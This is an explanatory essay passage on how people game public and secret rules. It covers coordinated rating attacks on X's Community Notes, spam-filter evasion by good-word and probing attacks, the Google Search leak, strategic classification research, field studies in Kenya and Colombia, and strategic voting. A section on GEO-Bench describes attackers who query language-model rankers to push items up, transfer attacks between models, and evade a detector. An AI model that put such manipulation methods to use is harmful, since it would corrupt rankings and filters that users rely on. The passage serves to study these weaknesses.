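In another set of simulations, the bad raters marked down only helpful notes that leaned to one side. When they made up about 20% of the crowd, they kept every such note off the site, while notes leaning the other way appeared much as before. Fewer bad raters were needed when honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to which side they favoured. Depending on these conditions, 5% to 19% of the crowd could hide 90% of the targeted notes.

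These percentages represent far more accounts than the ten in the other study because the aim is larger. X has about 605,000 active contributors a month, so 12% would be roughly 73,000 accounts. At $3 each, their phone numbers would cost about $218,000 a month. A government could afford that, but such a big operation would be hard to hide. A large faction of real contributors who voted this way would have the same effect at no cost.

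Simulation let the researchers count mistakes that would be invisible in real data. Nobody has a list of the truly helpful notes on X, so nobody can say exactly how many the algorithm misses. Simulation also let the researchers change one condition at a time, which they did across more than 15,000 artificial datasets.

But a simulation cannot show how many bad raters X has or how they behave. The simulated bad raters could tell from a note's true score whether it deserved to appear, while real people have to guess. In the simulation, nobody noticed the attack and responded by recruiting more honest raters or changing the code. The 12% figure is a sign that the filter can fail suddenly, not an estimate of when it would fail on X.

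The test needed X's code but not X's permission. The researchers could not repeat it for Meta or TikTok.

### Has anyone manipulated Community Notes?

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the British election of 2024. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others in the Conservative Party. They also wrote notes, sometimes with identical wording, saying the tweets needed no correction. An unusually high share of the corrective notes disappeared. Indicator says this may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes, but it could not find out who was responsible.

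The Tow Center for Digital Journalism reported a simpler method in CJR's *Get Noted* (2025). A Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of the channel's X posts as unhelpful. The note, which corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy, disappeared from the post about a day later. The Tow Center found at least twenty more appeals like this by the same channel and another.

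The coordination is clear in both cases, but its effect is harder to establish. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024 and found that 30.2% later disappeared. Notes on political posts and on posts by influential users were especially likely to disappear. A prime minister's election campaign tweets fall into both categories, so many of the notes on them might have disappeared even without the five accounts.

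Chuai and colleagues found that the number of ratings rises sharply once a note is displayed. Contributors whose views resemble those of the note's author tend to add support, and those with opposing views add negative ratings. The data cannot show how much of this is sincere disagreement and how much is organised.

Ordinary partisan disagreement can look like coordinated manipulation, because either can keep a note from appearing. In June 2026, posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. He had received 21,870, but an automated news feed had added the votes for his group of candidates a minute after the others. Contributors proposed more than 50 notes to correct the claim. None appeared, although they received plenty of ratings. Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck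 the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) attributes this to disagreement along party lines, which let one side block the correction of a basic fact.

Elon Musk, X's owner, wrote in February 2025 that governments and traditional media were increasingly gaming Community Notes. Engadget's *Elon Musk wants to 'fix' Community Notes on X* (2025) connects the complaint to notes about President Zelensky of Ukraine. Musk gave no evidence of coordinated rating in his post. Because the ratings are public, he could have pointed to the accounts he suspected, as Indicator did.

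The five accounts and the Telegram channels didn't need to study the code. They only needed to know that negative ratings can remove a note, which X tells every contributor. Their method was also much cruder than synthetic consensus. That kind of attack might have happened unnoticed, since a successful one would look like genuine agreement.

### Who found the weaknesses

Openness did make the attack easier to plan. Selvam and colleagues note that well-resourced adversaries around the world have had access to Community Notes since 2022, so someone else could have worked out the same method long before X had population sampling.

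X might have repaired the flaw even if it had kept its code and data private, because most of the researchers worked for the company and could have studied the same files. They do credit the open code and data with making their work possible, and X deployed its new defences before the study came out. Meta could invite university researchers to test its own system under a confidentiality agreement and fix what they found, but the public would learn of the flaw and the repair only if Meta chose to announce them.

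The Indiana study is better evidence for openness, because the researchers had no such access and X had less control over what they published. They didn't propose a fix, but Goyal and colleagues, who also worked from the public files, did. Their scoring rule gives more weight to contributors whose ratings track a note's quality once the model has allowed for their viewpoint. They tested it by adding artificial attacks to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American election. In these attacks, groups of 10 to 80 established raters gave the lowest rating to good notes from the other side. Under the new rule, the scores of the targeted notes moved 8% to 39% less than under X's basic model.

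The proposed rule therefore weakens such attacks without stopping them. It would probably do less against synthetic consensus, where the accounts first build a record of sensible-looking ratings. But unlike most defences, it doesn't slow honest notes down. It needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy.

Close study of the formula also led Selvam and colleagues to prove that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, a fault that few people would have guessed from the results alone. Suppose that everyone who has rated a note sits near −0.5 on the scale of viewpoints and finds it helpful. The best-fitting line through their ratings is almost flat. If someone at −1 then rates the note "not helpful", the left end of the line drops and the line tilts upwards to the right. This raises the line's height at zero, from which the program gets the note score, and so helps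 the note to appear.

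## Why do spam filters and search engines hide their rules, and how long does the secret last?

Spam control was once fairly public, according to *Agentic AI* (2026). Email administrators used keyword rules and shared blocklists of suspect senders, which they maintained together, and they argued their disputes in technical forums and through legal challenges. This changed from the mid-2000s. Spam had become an industry, and defenders turned to classifiers (programs that learn to sort messages) trained on mail pooled from many organisations.

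A classifier of this kind is an aggregation rule, because it turns some users' labels of "junk" or "legitimate" into numbers that determine which messages everyone else receives.

### How a filter scores a message

Naive Bayes, a popular early design, compares how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It makes the "naive" assumption that words occur independently of each other, which lets it simply add up the evidence from each one:

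score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over the words in the message, of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

P(spam) is the share of all mail that is spam, and P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. Each term in the sum is a word's weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks a message if its score exceeds a threshold.

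Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero, and that the threshold is 4. With logarithms to base 2, three invented words get these weights:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 16% | 1% | +4 |
| offer | 20% | 5% | +2 |
| meeting | 1% | 8% | −3 |

A message with "pills" and "offer" scores 6, which means odds of 64 to 1 that it is spam, so the filter blocks it. If the sender adds "meeting" at the bottom, the score falls to 3 and the filter lets the message through. Researchers call this a good-word attack. A sender who could read the weights would know that adding "meeting" was enough.

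Guessing which words will get spam past a filter is harder. In Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), adding random dictionary words made spam look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already padded their messages with them.

### The case for secrecy

Spammers can easily reword a message and send the new version within hours, so publishing a filter's weights would quickly make the filter less effective. If the weights stay secret, the operator can retrain the filter overnight without warning anyone. A town that quietly changed its voting threshold would owe its voters an explanation, but the filter's operator owes spammers none, because nobody has a right to have spam delivered.

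Search engines face a similar problem with websites. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, including the "spam score" it gives each page (Fortune, 2025). Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, objected in an affidavit that "Fighting spam depends on obscurity". According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026), she cited spammers who buy or hack legitimate websites and replace the content. If the scores leaked, these spammers could pick out the sites that Google trusts most without knowing how it calculates the scores.

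That is a good argument for keeping the scores secret, though Google also had commercial reasons to resist the order. Mehta has since refused an immediate pause as premature. According to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*, he reasoned that there was no concrete basis yet for judging the harm because the details of the data-sharing were unsettled. Reid also claimed more broadly that outside knowledge of spam-fighting signals "eliminates the value" of them. That claim is much harder to defend, because attackers can learn a lot about a hidden filter anyway and one well-known filter publishes its rules.

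### Learning a hidden filter by sending it email

An attacker with an account behind the filter can send messages to it and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek simulated this with two filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter's weights are set to sort the training messages as accurately as possible.

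The simulated attacker starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. This message is barely over the threshold, so the attacker uses it to test each dictionary word separately. A word is good if adding it gets the message through. A longer version of the attack also ranks the good words by strength. The table gives the number of words that would get half of the blocked spam through.

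| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words needed | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Find some good words | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Find the best words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Even the attacker who ran no tests did fairly well by choosing words that are common in ordinary English text but rare in spam. Secrecy cannot prevent this, since both kinds of text are easy to collect. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes under normal conditions, but it was easier to fool once the attacker had run tests, because it gave some words very large weights.

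For someone sending 10 million emails, 69,000 test messages add about 0.7% to the total. They would probably not be worth sending to get past a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts.

In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how close an attacker can get to the disguise that changes the fewest words. They proved that working out which features of such a filter matter can be computationally intractable, but an attacker doesn't need to know which ones do. Their algorithm starts from a message that gets through and keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, for as long as the filter lets the result pass. The resulting disguise never uses more than twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of features.

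In the simulations, the attack did better than this guarantee. More than half the disguises were within 17% of the minimum, and the worst was 50% above it. The median number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 with a list of 1,000 words to 261,000 with 23,000 words against naive Bayes. In 16% to 28% of runs the attacker could not find a starting point, although another pair of messages might have provided one. So an attacker can evade a filter even when the operator keeps nearly all its weights secret.

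These filters did not change while the attacker studied them, but real filters can. Lowd and Meek found that retraining was the only effective defence. Before retraining, an attacker using the best good words could reduce the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. Once retrained on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally. But the attacker in this test kept using the old word list and did not probe the retrained filters, so the test doesn't show whether retraining would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

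Spammers were using the same approach in practice. *Spam* (2004), a blog post by a developer of the open-source filter SpamAssassin, describes them opening accounts at AOL, Yahoo, Hotmail and Gmail and sending test messages until something got through. The developer had also found the manual for Send-Safe, a program for sending spam. It described a feature that added random text to each copy of a message to evade filters that recognise known spam by a digital fingerprint. SpamAssassin's team had long assumed that the feature was a response to public fingerprint databases, but according to the manual, its target was AOL's private system. One manual can't show what most spammers did, but in this case they worked to evade a hidden filter and apparently ignored the public ones.

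### The Google Search leak

Secrets also get out by accident. On 27 March 2024 Google put internal documentation for its search systems in a public code repository, and by the time it removed the documentation on 7 May, an automated service had copied it. In *Secrets from the Algorithm*, King (2024), a search consultant, counted 14,014 attributes, or types of stored data. Many appeared to be ranking signals, and King compared the attributes with what Google's staff had said in public.

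| Public statement | In the leaked documentation | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Google has no overall "domain authority" score | An attribute called siteAuthority, used in a ranking system | How Google calculates it, and whether the denials referred to another company's metric of that name |
| Using clicks directly in ranking would be a mistake | Counts of good clicks, bad clicks and longest clicks for a system called NavBoost | How much the clicks count |
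| There is no "sandbox" that holds back new sites | An attribute called hostAge, used "to sandbox fresh spam" | Whether it affects honest new sites |
| Google does not use data from its Chrome browser for ranking | A count of Chrome views for each site, in a module on page quality | Whether the count affects ranking |

Google confirmed that the documents were real but warned against drawing conclusions from "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information". It declined to discuss particular signals because doing so could help spammers, according to MediaPost's *Google Says Leaked Search Docs Are Real, But Cautions Industry On Context*. heise online's *Accidental look behind the scenes* says the company did not respond to the accusation that the documents showed it had lied.

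The evidence on clicks is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on the leak alone. Pandu Nayak of Google had testified in the antitrust case that NavBoost had existed since about 2005 and used 13 months of click data. King also found that the documentation describes users as voters, whose clicks are stored as votes. NavBoost therefore combines the judgements of a vast number of people, most of whom presumably didn't know that their clicks counted as votes.

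The details of this system stayed hidden for well over a decade, but the general idea became public much sooner. A 2007 patent described how click records could change search results, and Rand Fishkin, a search marketer, ran experiments to test the effect of clicks. Google's Gary Illyes dismissed such theories as "generally made up crap". In May 2024 Fishkin, by then at the research company SparkToro, received an email from someone offering access to the leaked documents.

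King first calls Google's statements lies, then suggests more charitably that they were meant to mislead spammers. The statements also misled honest website owners. Google could have kept its signals secret by refusing to comment, as it did after the leak, without discrediting people who had measured something real.

The leak is a poor test of Reid's warning, however, because it contained no formulas or weights. Spammers could learn from it what Google stores about a page, but not how much any of it matters. The antitrust case is revealing more, including information about Google's use of Chrome data and users' interactions with search results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025).

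### A spam filter with public rules

SpamAssassin publishes its rules and the points each one adds to a message's score. Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* treats keeping the rules secret as an example of relying on security through obscurity.

One of their arguments is that many spammers never read the rules. SpamAssassin had a rule for the phrase "My Wife, Jody", which appeared in chain letters from the 1990s, and it kept catching new spam for years. Other rules detect quirks in the software that sends the spam. Most spammers don't write this software, so they have to wait for its developer to notice the rule, fix the program and release a new version. According to Apache SpamAssassin, that can take several months, many spammers keep using old versions for years, and those with pirated copies often can't update at all.

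So attackers adapt a message's wording within hours, but not everything that a filter can measure. The same page on secret rules argues that publishing a rule also exposes it to more testing and lets more people improve it.

Apache SpamAssassin's *Welcome to SpamAssassin* lists several methods that the filter uses besides its written rules, including blocklists that a mail server can look up online and a Bayesian filter like the one described above. The blocklists record the reputation of the machine that sent a message, so spammers who send mail through hijacked home computers can't keep those computers off a list by rewording the mail.

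The Bayesian filter can learn from the mail of one organisation or person. An archaeologist's filter might learn that "stratigraphy" is a strong sign of a legitimate message, while an accountant's probably wouldn't. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposed defence that gives more weight to words that an attacker is unlikely to guess the recipient uses. The points for the public rules can also vary. An Apache SpamAssassin manual explains that one rule may have four scores, depending on whether the Bayesian filter and the online checks are switched on. A spammer who has read the manual still doesn't know how each recipient has set up the program.

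These local weights work much like a cryptographic key. They differ between installations, and the owner can replace them by retraining while the program stays public. But this only works because each recipient can have a different filter. Community Notes has to make one decision about each note for everyone, so it can't give each reader a private set of weights.

Public rules still become less effective over time. Schroder (2010), in *Tip of the Trade*, estimated that a standard SpamAssassin installation was only about 80% effective and said that it got worse as spammers learned to avoid the rules. The remedy was sa-update, a program that automatically downloads and installs rules written since the last release (Apache SpamAssassin, *sa-update*). Neither source compares SpamAssassin with a secret filter of the same age, so they can't show how much of the decline was due to publishing the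 rules. Lowd and Meek's hidden filters also failed until someone retrained them.

### Probing with language models

Language models have made it much easier to produce plausible variations of a message. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the email security company Barracuda to estimate how much unwanted mail AI writes. They calibrated their detectors on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which people almost certainly wrote. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025, AI had generated 51% of the spam in the sample. Some messages seemed to be reworded copies of each other, and Barracuda thinks attackers were testing which versions got past defences and attracted clicks. That is plausible, but attackers may also have reworded messages just to avoid fingerprint matching, without checking which versions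 worked.

The evidence on rankings is more direct. Companies increasingly use language models to rank products and documents, and sellers can edit their descriptions to move up. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of doing this on 729 items, mostly in lists of ten. Most of the simulated attackers could not see the prompt containing the ranking model's instructions.

Some attackers had the model's full weights and used them to calculate which text to add. Without the prompt, the best of these methods moved an item up by only about 0.3 places in a list of ten. An attacker without the weights who could test candidate texts on the working system gained about 1.6 places and moved 24% of items to the top. This took an average of 74 runs of the ranking model per item. Asking another language model to improve the description, with no testing, gained up to 1.1 places.

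In this experiment, an attacker gained more from being able to ask questions than from knowing the parameters. The researchers did not test an attacker who had both the prompt and the weights, so the results don't show that publishing the prompt would be harmless. The models were also small by current standards, and all the tests ran offline.

Limiting the number of queries may not help much either. Texts the attacker developed on one model kept most of their effect on two others, and about half on a third. An attacker might therefore practise on a similar public model, where the operator would never see the test messages. However, all the models in the experiment received the same ranking prompt, so this might work less well against a system with different instructions.

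Nimase and colleagues also used another language model to detect the edited texts, setting its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions. It caught 60% of the texts from one version of the testing attack, but only 22% when a different model had written them. None of the attackers had tried to fool this detector, so one that did might evade it more often.

### When obscurity buys useful time

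A secret rule is most useful if it changes before an attacker has finished learning it. The attack on the maximum entropy filter needed 4,262 messages to find good words. Suppose, for illustration, that each account can receive 500 test messages a day without arousing suspicion, and that the operator retrains the filter every week, making the old word list useless. An attacker with one account would need eight and a half days, so the filter would change before the testing was finished. With twenty accounts, the testing would take about ten hours and leave more than six days to use the results. Weekly retraining would then offer little protection unless the operator could also detect the twenty accounts.

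Operators can try to slow the testing by making the answers unreliable. If a filter gave the wrong answer at random 10% of the time, an attacker could send each test three times and take the majority answer, which would reduce the error rate to 2.8%. The attacker would need three times as many messages, but honest users would still get the wrong answer one time in ten. Making each test expensive or slow harms honest users less. That is difficult for Community Notes because it has to display its decisions publicly, which shows every attacker whether an attempt has worked.

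The secret should also do little harm to people whom the rule treats wrongly. With email filters, the harm can be fairly small, because someone who finds a legitimate message in the junk folder can move it to the inbox and give the filter a corrected example to learn from. But the owner of a legitimate new website that Google mistakes for spam may see only that few people visit, and may have read Google's assurance that there is no sandbox.

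## When does a secret rule work better in theory and in field studies?

An operator that expects people to game its rule can hide the rule, put up with the damage, or publish a rule that takes the gaming into account. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the third option as a mathematical game, which later researchers have used to compare published rules with secret ones.

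### Raising the bar instead of hiding it

Hardt and colleagues use the example of a school that wants to admit pupils who will do well. Success at school is highly correlated with the number of books in the parents' home, so in theory the school could select pupils by counting books. But parents who learned of the rule could buy an attic full of unread books.

In the game, the operator first commits to a rule, *f*, which accepts or rejects people according to their features. Each person knows the rule and can change their features from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so someone the rule would reject makes the lowest-cost change that secures acceptance, provided the cost is less than 2. The operator wants the rule's decisions after these changes to match what people deserved on their original features as often as possible.

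In an invented example, ten families own 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 books, and each will buy up to 20 more to win a school place. The school wants the five pupils whose homes already have at least 50 books, because they would do well. If it publishes a cut-off of 50, the families with 35 and 45 books buy enough to reach it, and the school admits two pupils it didn't want. If it publishes a cut-off of 70, those two families would need more than 20 books, so they don't buy any. The families with 55 and 65 books buy 15 and 5 more, and the school admits only the five pupils it wanted.

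The higher published cut-off is therefore as accurate as a secret cut-off of 50 that nobody games. But two deserving families had to buy 20 useless books between them to get their places. The method also relies on families being alike in how many books they would buy for a place. If the family with 5 books would buy 60 more and the family with 55 would buy none, no cut-off could admit the family with 55 without also admitting the family with 5.

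Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate a nearly optimal rule when costs are "separable", which roughly means that the cost of a change is the price of where a person ends up minus the value of where they started. Books fit this description. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it in a reasonable time for large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a locally best rule, which small adjustments cannot improve, is also intractable under a standard assumption in computer science.

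A rough model of the costs may be enough in practice. Hardt and colleagues tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and estimated what each change would cost a spammer in lost revenue. Removing a link to malware, for example, defeats the purpose of the message. Their rule beat a standard classifier once there was even a little gaming, and still did when they deliberately used the wrong costs.

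They write that "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", but accept that for some problems the analysis may show that only a secret rule performs well.

### When hiding a rule hurts its owner

A cautious school might raise the cut-off to 70 and keep it secret. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) showed how this can backfire. Families will still try to work out the cut-off, perhaps by asking whose children got in, and will act on their guess.

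| Actual cut-off | What families believe | Who buys books | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 (published) | 35 and 45 | Two pupils wrongly admitted |
| 70 | 70 (published) | 55 and 65 | None |
| 70 | 50 (secret, guess too low) | 35 and 45 | Two pupils wrongly rejected |
| 70 | 80 (secret, guess too high) | 65 and 75 | One pupil wrongly rejected |
| 50 | 30 (secret, guess too low) | 15 and 25 | None |

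In the third row, the families with 55 and 65 books think they are safe and do nothing, so they lose places they deserved. In the fourth row, the family with 55 books gives up because it thinks it would need 25 more books.

Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the operator's error rate when people respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the real one:

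price of opacity = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

Here *f̂* is the rule that people think is in use. With a cut-off of 70, the price is 20 percentage points if families guess 50 and 10 points if they guess 80. The price can also be negative, as in the last row, where the school has made no allowance for gaming and secrecy prevents the two mistakes it would make if it published its cut-off of 50. In this example, secrecy helps the school that ignored gaming and harms the one that prepared for it.

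A small misunderstanding can affect many people, because those who change their features stop as soon as they think they have done enough. If every family believed that the cut-off was 69 books instead of 70, the families that started with 55 and 65 would both stop at 69, one short of the cut-off.

Ghalme and colleagues also proved that everyone whose result changes because of secrecy goes from acceptance to rejection. Secrecy always raises the error rate when it changes the results of more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong. Suppose a published rule is wrong about 5% of people, and hiding it would change the result for 12%. At most 5% would be corrections, so at least 7% would be new mistakes, and the error rate would rise by at least two percentage points.

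To see how much hiding the rule might increase errors, the researchers used 20,222 loan applications from the lending website Prosper. They simulated applicants who could alter six features, such as the number of credit inquiries, after seeing decisions about other people. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few decisions, and by about 4 when they had seen 4,096. In an artificial dataset with one feature, the increase fell from about 50 points to 30 as applicants saw more decisions, then stayed there even though their estimates of the rule had become almost exactly right.

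Poorly connected applicants, who had few decisions to learn from, did worst. Roughly half of the qualified applicants in this group who would have succeeded with full information failed. One simulated borrower already qualified for a loan, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she concluded that she needed to change her details. She lost the loan because of the change.

These applicants were simulated, and the correct decisions were defined by Prosper's own risk scores, not by whether people repaid. The lender also prepared for applicants who knew its rule exactly. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender able to predict what applicants would guess about its rule could take those guesses into account. But a lender that keeps its rule secret usually can't see what people believe about the rule.

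### Paying Kenyans to fool an app

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested secret and disclosed rules on 1,557 people in Nairobi, where many people borrow through apps that judge applicants by how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid participants according to what it inferred about them. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, but not the content of calls or messages.

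The researchers first recorded how people used their phones when nothing depended on it. They then measured how easy each behaviour was to fake by paying people for one behaviour at a time, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to each cent of reward as the number of people called during working hours did.

In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, say, high earners. The researchers randomly varied whether payments followed an ordinary statistical rule or one that accounted for manipulation, and whether participants could see the rule. In the 2026 online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues explain that the disclosed version gave the payment formula in everyday language, with sliders that showed what different numbers of calls and texts would earn.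 After seeing a formula, participants never received a challenge with a hidden formula about the same characteristic.

The manipulation-aware rule relies on a model in which each further change in behaviour costs a person more than the last. People keep changing until the extra cost equals the reward, which gives:

change in behaviour = reward per action ÷ cost parameter

The ordinary rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, because high earners sent fewer. The cost parameter for texts was 0.035, so the formula predicts that a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The manipulation-aware rule cut the deduction to 0.107 cents, which would reduce the drop to about three texts. It barely changed the reward for making calls, which were much harder to fake.

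If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the operator could adjust for it, as the school did with its cut-off. But Björkegren and colleagues estimated that people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming the rule twice as easy as those at the 10th. A rule that gives texts a large weight therefore starts to measure skill at gaming as well as income, and the remedy is to reduce the weight.

Across all the characteristics that the app tried to guess, the typical error in a week's payment was:

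| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. Replacing the secret ordinary rule with a disclosed manipulation-aware one would increase error by 9.3%, from $3.78 to $4.13, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

Secrecy made payments in Kenya more accurate, even under the rule that took gaming into account, whereas hiding such a rule in the loan simulation made it less accurate. The results probably differ because Kenyan payments changed gradually. Someone who made one call too few lost less than a cent, while an applicant who falls just short of a cut-off loses the whole loan. Secrecy is more likely to backfire when a decision is all or nothing.

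The experiment probably also overstates the benefit of secrecy. The challenges changed every week, so participants had little time to work out a hidden rule. Under secrecy, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% under disclosure. Real borrowers can be more patient. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

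The rules were also poor predictors to begin with. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. A lender with better data might lose more or less accuracy by disclosing its rule.

The researchers simulated the usual alternative, repeatedly retraining a secret rule. In one simulation, an ordinary rule first gave a large weight to a behaviour that was easy to fake. Once people faked it, retraining cut the weight to almost nothing. People then stopped faking it, the next retraining restored the weight, and the cycle began again. The rule looked accurate on each new set of training data but performed terribly every time the operator used it. Retraining did better with data from the Kenyan experiment. It came close to the manipulation-aware rule after about four rounds, but then got worse.

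### What Colombian officials did with the formula

In Kenya, the people who saw the formula had to change their own behaviour to benefit from it, whereas in Colombia, officials who controlled other people's data learned the formula. Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed poor households and used their answers on housing, utilities, education and family size to give each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. An urban family scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance.

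Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined about 18 million individual urban records from this system. Municipal officials learned the formula some time after July 1997. A sharp break then appeared in the distribution, with far more families at or just below a score of 47 than just above it.

Economic change does not explain the break. Camacho and Conover calculated scores from three national household surveys in which nobody had a reason to cheat, and found a smooth distribution. They also looked for municipalities where an unusually high share of families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97% scored below 47, and 91% were interviewed after 1997.

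Most recorded scores matched what the formula gave for the recorded answers, so the cheating had mostly happened in the answers. Someone who invents answers to produce a particular score needs to know how much each one counts. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, reports that the published Colombian paper put the manipulation at the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget.

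This is the clearest field evidence that disclosing a formula can do serious harm. But raising the published threshold would not have solved the problem, because that works only if changing a feature takes effort or money, and an official can write "no refrigerator" as easily as "refrigerator". Colombia needed a way to check the answers, such as searching for near-identical interviews. Camacho and Conover could also check whether the scores matched the answers, but only because they too had the formula.

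Politics also influenced the system before 1997, despite the secrecy. Many people then believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and local politicians held more interviews around elections. The manipulation changed form when the public learned that qualifying depended on the score.

The evidence is also more about disclosure to insiders than disclosure to everyone. The break at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were close, which gave politicians more reason to buy support. It appeared smaller in places with more community organisations and higher newspaper circulation. Those differences are only suggestive, since such places differ in many other ways, but they fit the idea that officials cheat less when others are watching.

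### Voters who don't know the voting method

A poverty score is supposed to measure a fact about a family, whereas a vote usually has no correct answer to compare the result with. Real participants game a vote mainly by misreporting what they want.

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that under almost every voting method, a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Their theorem covers methods that use voters' rankings to pick a single winner without chance, where voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win. The only exceptions are methods under which one voter always gets their first choice. The theorem doesn't establish how often a false ranking would help. A voter also has to recognise when it would, which usually means knowing a good deal about how other people will vote.

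Holliday and Pacuit (2019), in *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*, asked what happens if voters know all this but not which method will decide the result. Using a computer program, they found situations in which this uncertainty reduces or removes a voter's incentive to misreport.

Suppose eight people are choosing between three plans for a park. One of them, Ana, prefers A to B and B to C, and she knows how the others will vote:

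| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| One other | A | C | B |
| Three others | B | A | C |
| Two others | C | A | B |
| One other | C | B | A |

The town might choose the plan with the most first choices, with C winning any tie because it is the existing plan. Or it might give each plan two points for a first choice and one for a second, and choose the plan with the highest total.

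| Ana's ballot | Winner by first choices | Winner by points |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (A, B, C) | C, after a tie with B | A, by 9 points to B's 8 |
| False (B, A, C) | B, by 4 votes to 3 | B, by 9 points to A's 8 |

If Ana knows that first choices will decide the result, she should put B first, because that gets her B instead of C. If the town might use either method, the same lie could lose her A. Suppose the two methods are equally likely. An honest ballot then gives her an even chance of A or C, while the false one gives her B for certain. She should vote honestly if she thinks B is closer in value to C than to A, and lie if she thinks the reverse. So the uncertainty removes the incentive to lie for some voters in Ana's position, but not all.

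This works only if voters don't know the method until they have voted. A fixed method kept secret could leak, so the town could instead publish a list of methods and draw one in public after voting closes. But the same eight ballots would then produce A or C depending on the draw, and the town would have to justify that to the losers.

The town could also leave the method public and keep the ballots secret until voting closes, which would make it harder for Ana to tell whether a lie would help her.

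Uncertainty about a rule doesn't always discourage gaming. In the Kenyan researchers' model, people who care only about their average payment game just as much when they are unsure of the rule's weights, if their guesses are right on average. Uncertainty discourages people who dislike risk, or people like Ana, who could lose something valuable by guessing wrong.

### Rules that make honesty the best choice

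A rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, even with full knowledge of the rule. One example is the median, the middle value when the reports are sorted.

Suppose five people are deciding how many hours a library should open on Sundays, and their ideal answers are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10. If the town used the average, the result would be 4.8, and the person who wants 7 hours could raise it to 5.4 by reporting 10. The median is 4, and that person can't raise it, because 7 is already above it. Reporting 3 would lower the median to 3, which is further from what the person wants. Likewise, the people who want fewer than 4 hours can't lower the median, and the person who wants 4 already has it.

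For the median to avoid the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the options have to lie along a line and everyone has to prefer results closer to their own ideal. Someone who wants the library open all day or not at all, and thinks 4 hours would be worse than either, doesn't meet the second condition. Much of what people report also doesn't affect the median. If the two people who want 7 and 10 hours both wanted 5 instead, the result would still be 4.

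Publishing a strategyproof rule makes it more effective, because people who can't see the rule can't know that it's safe to be honest. The opposite is true of a spam filter, because anyone who understands its rule might exploit it.

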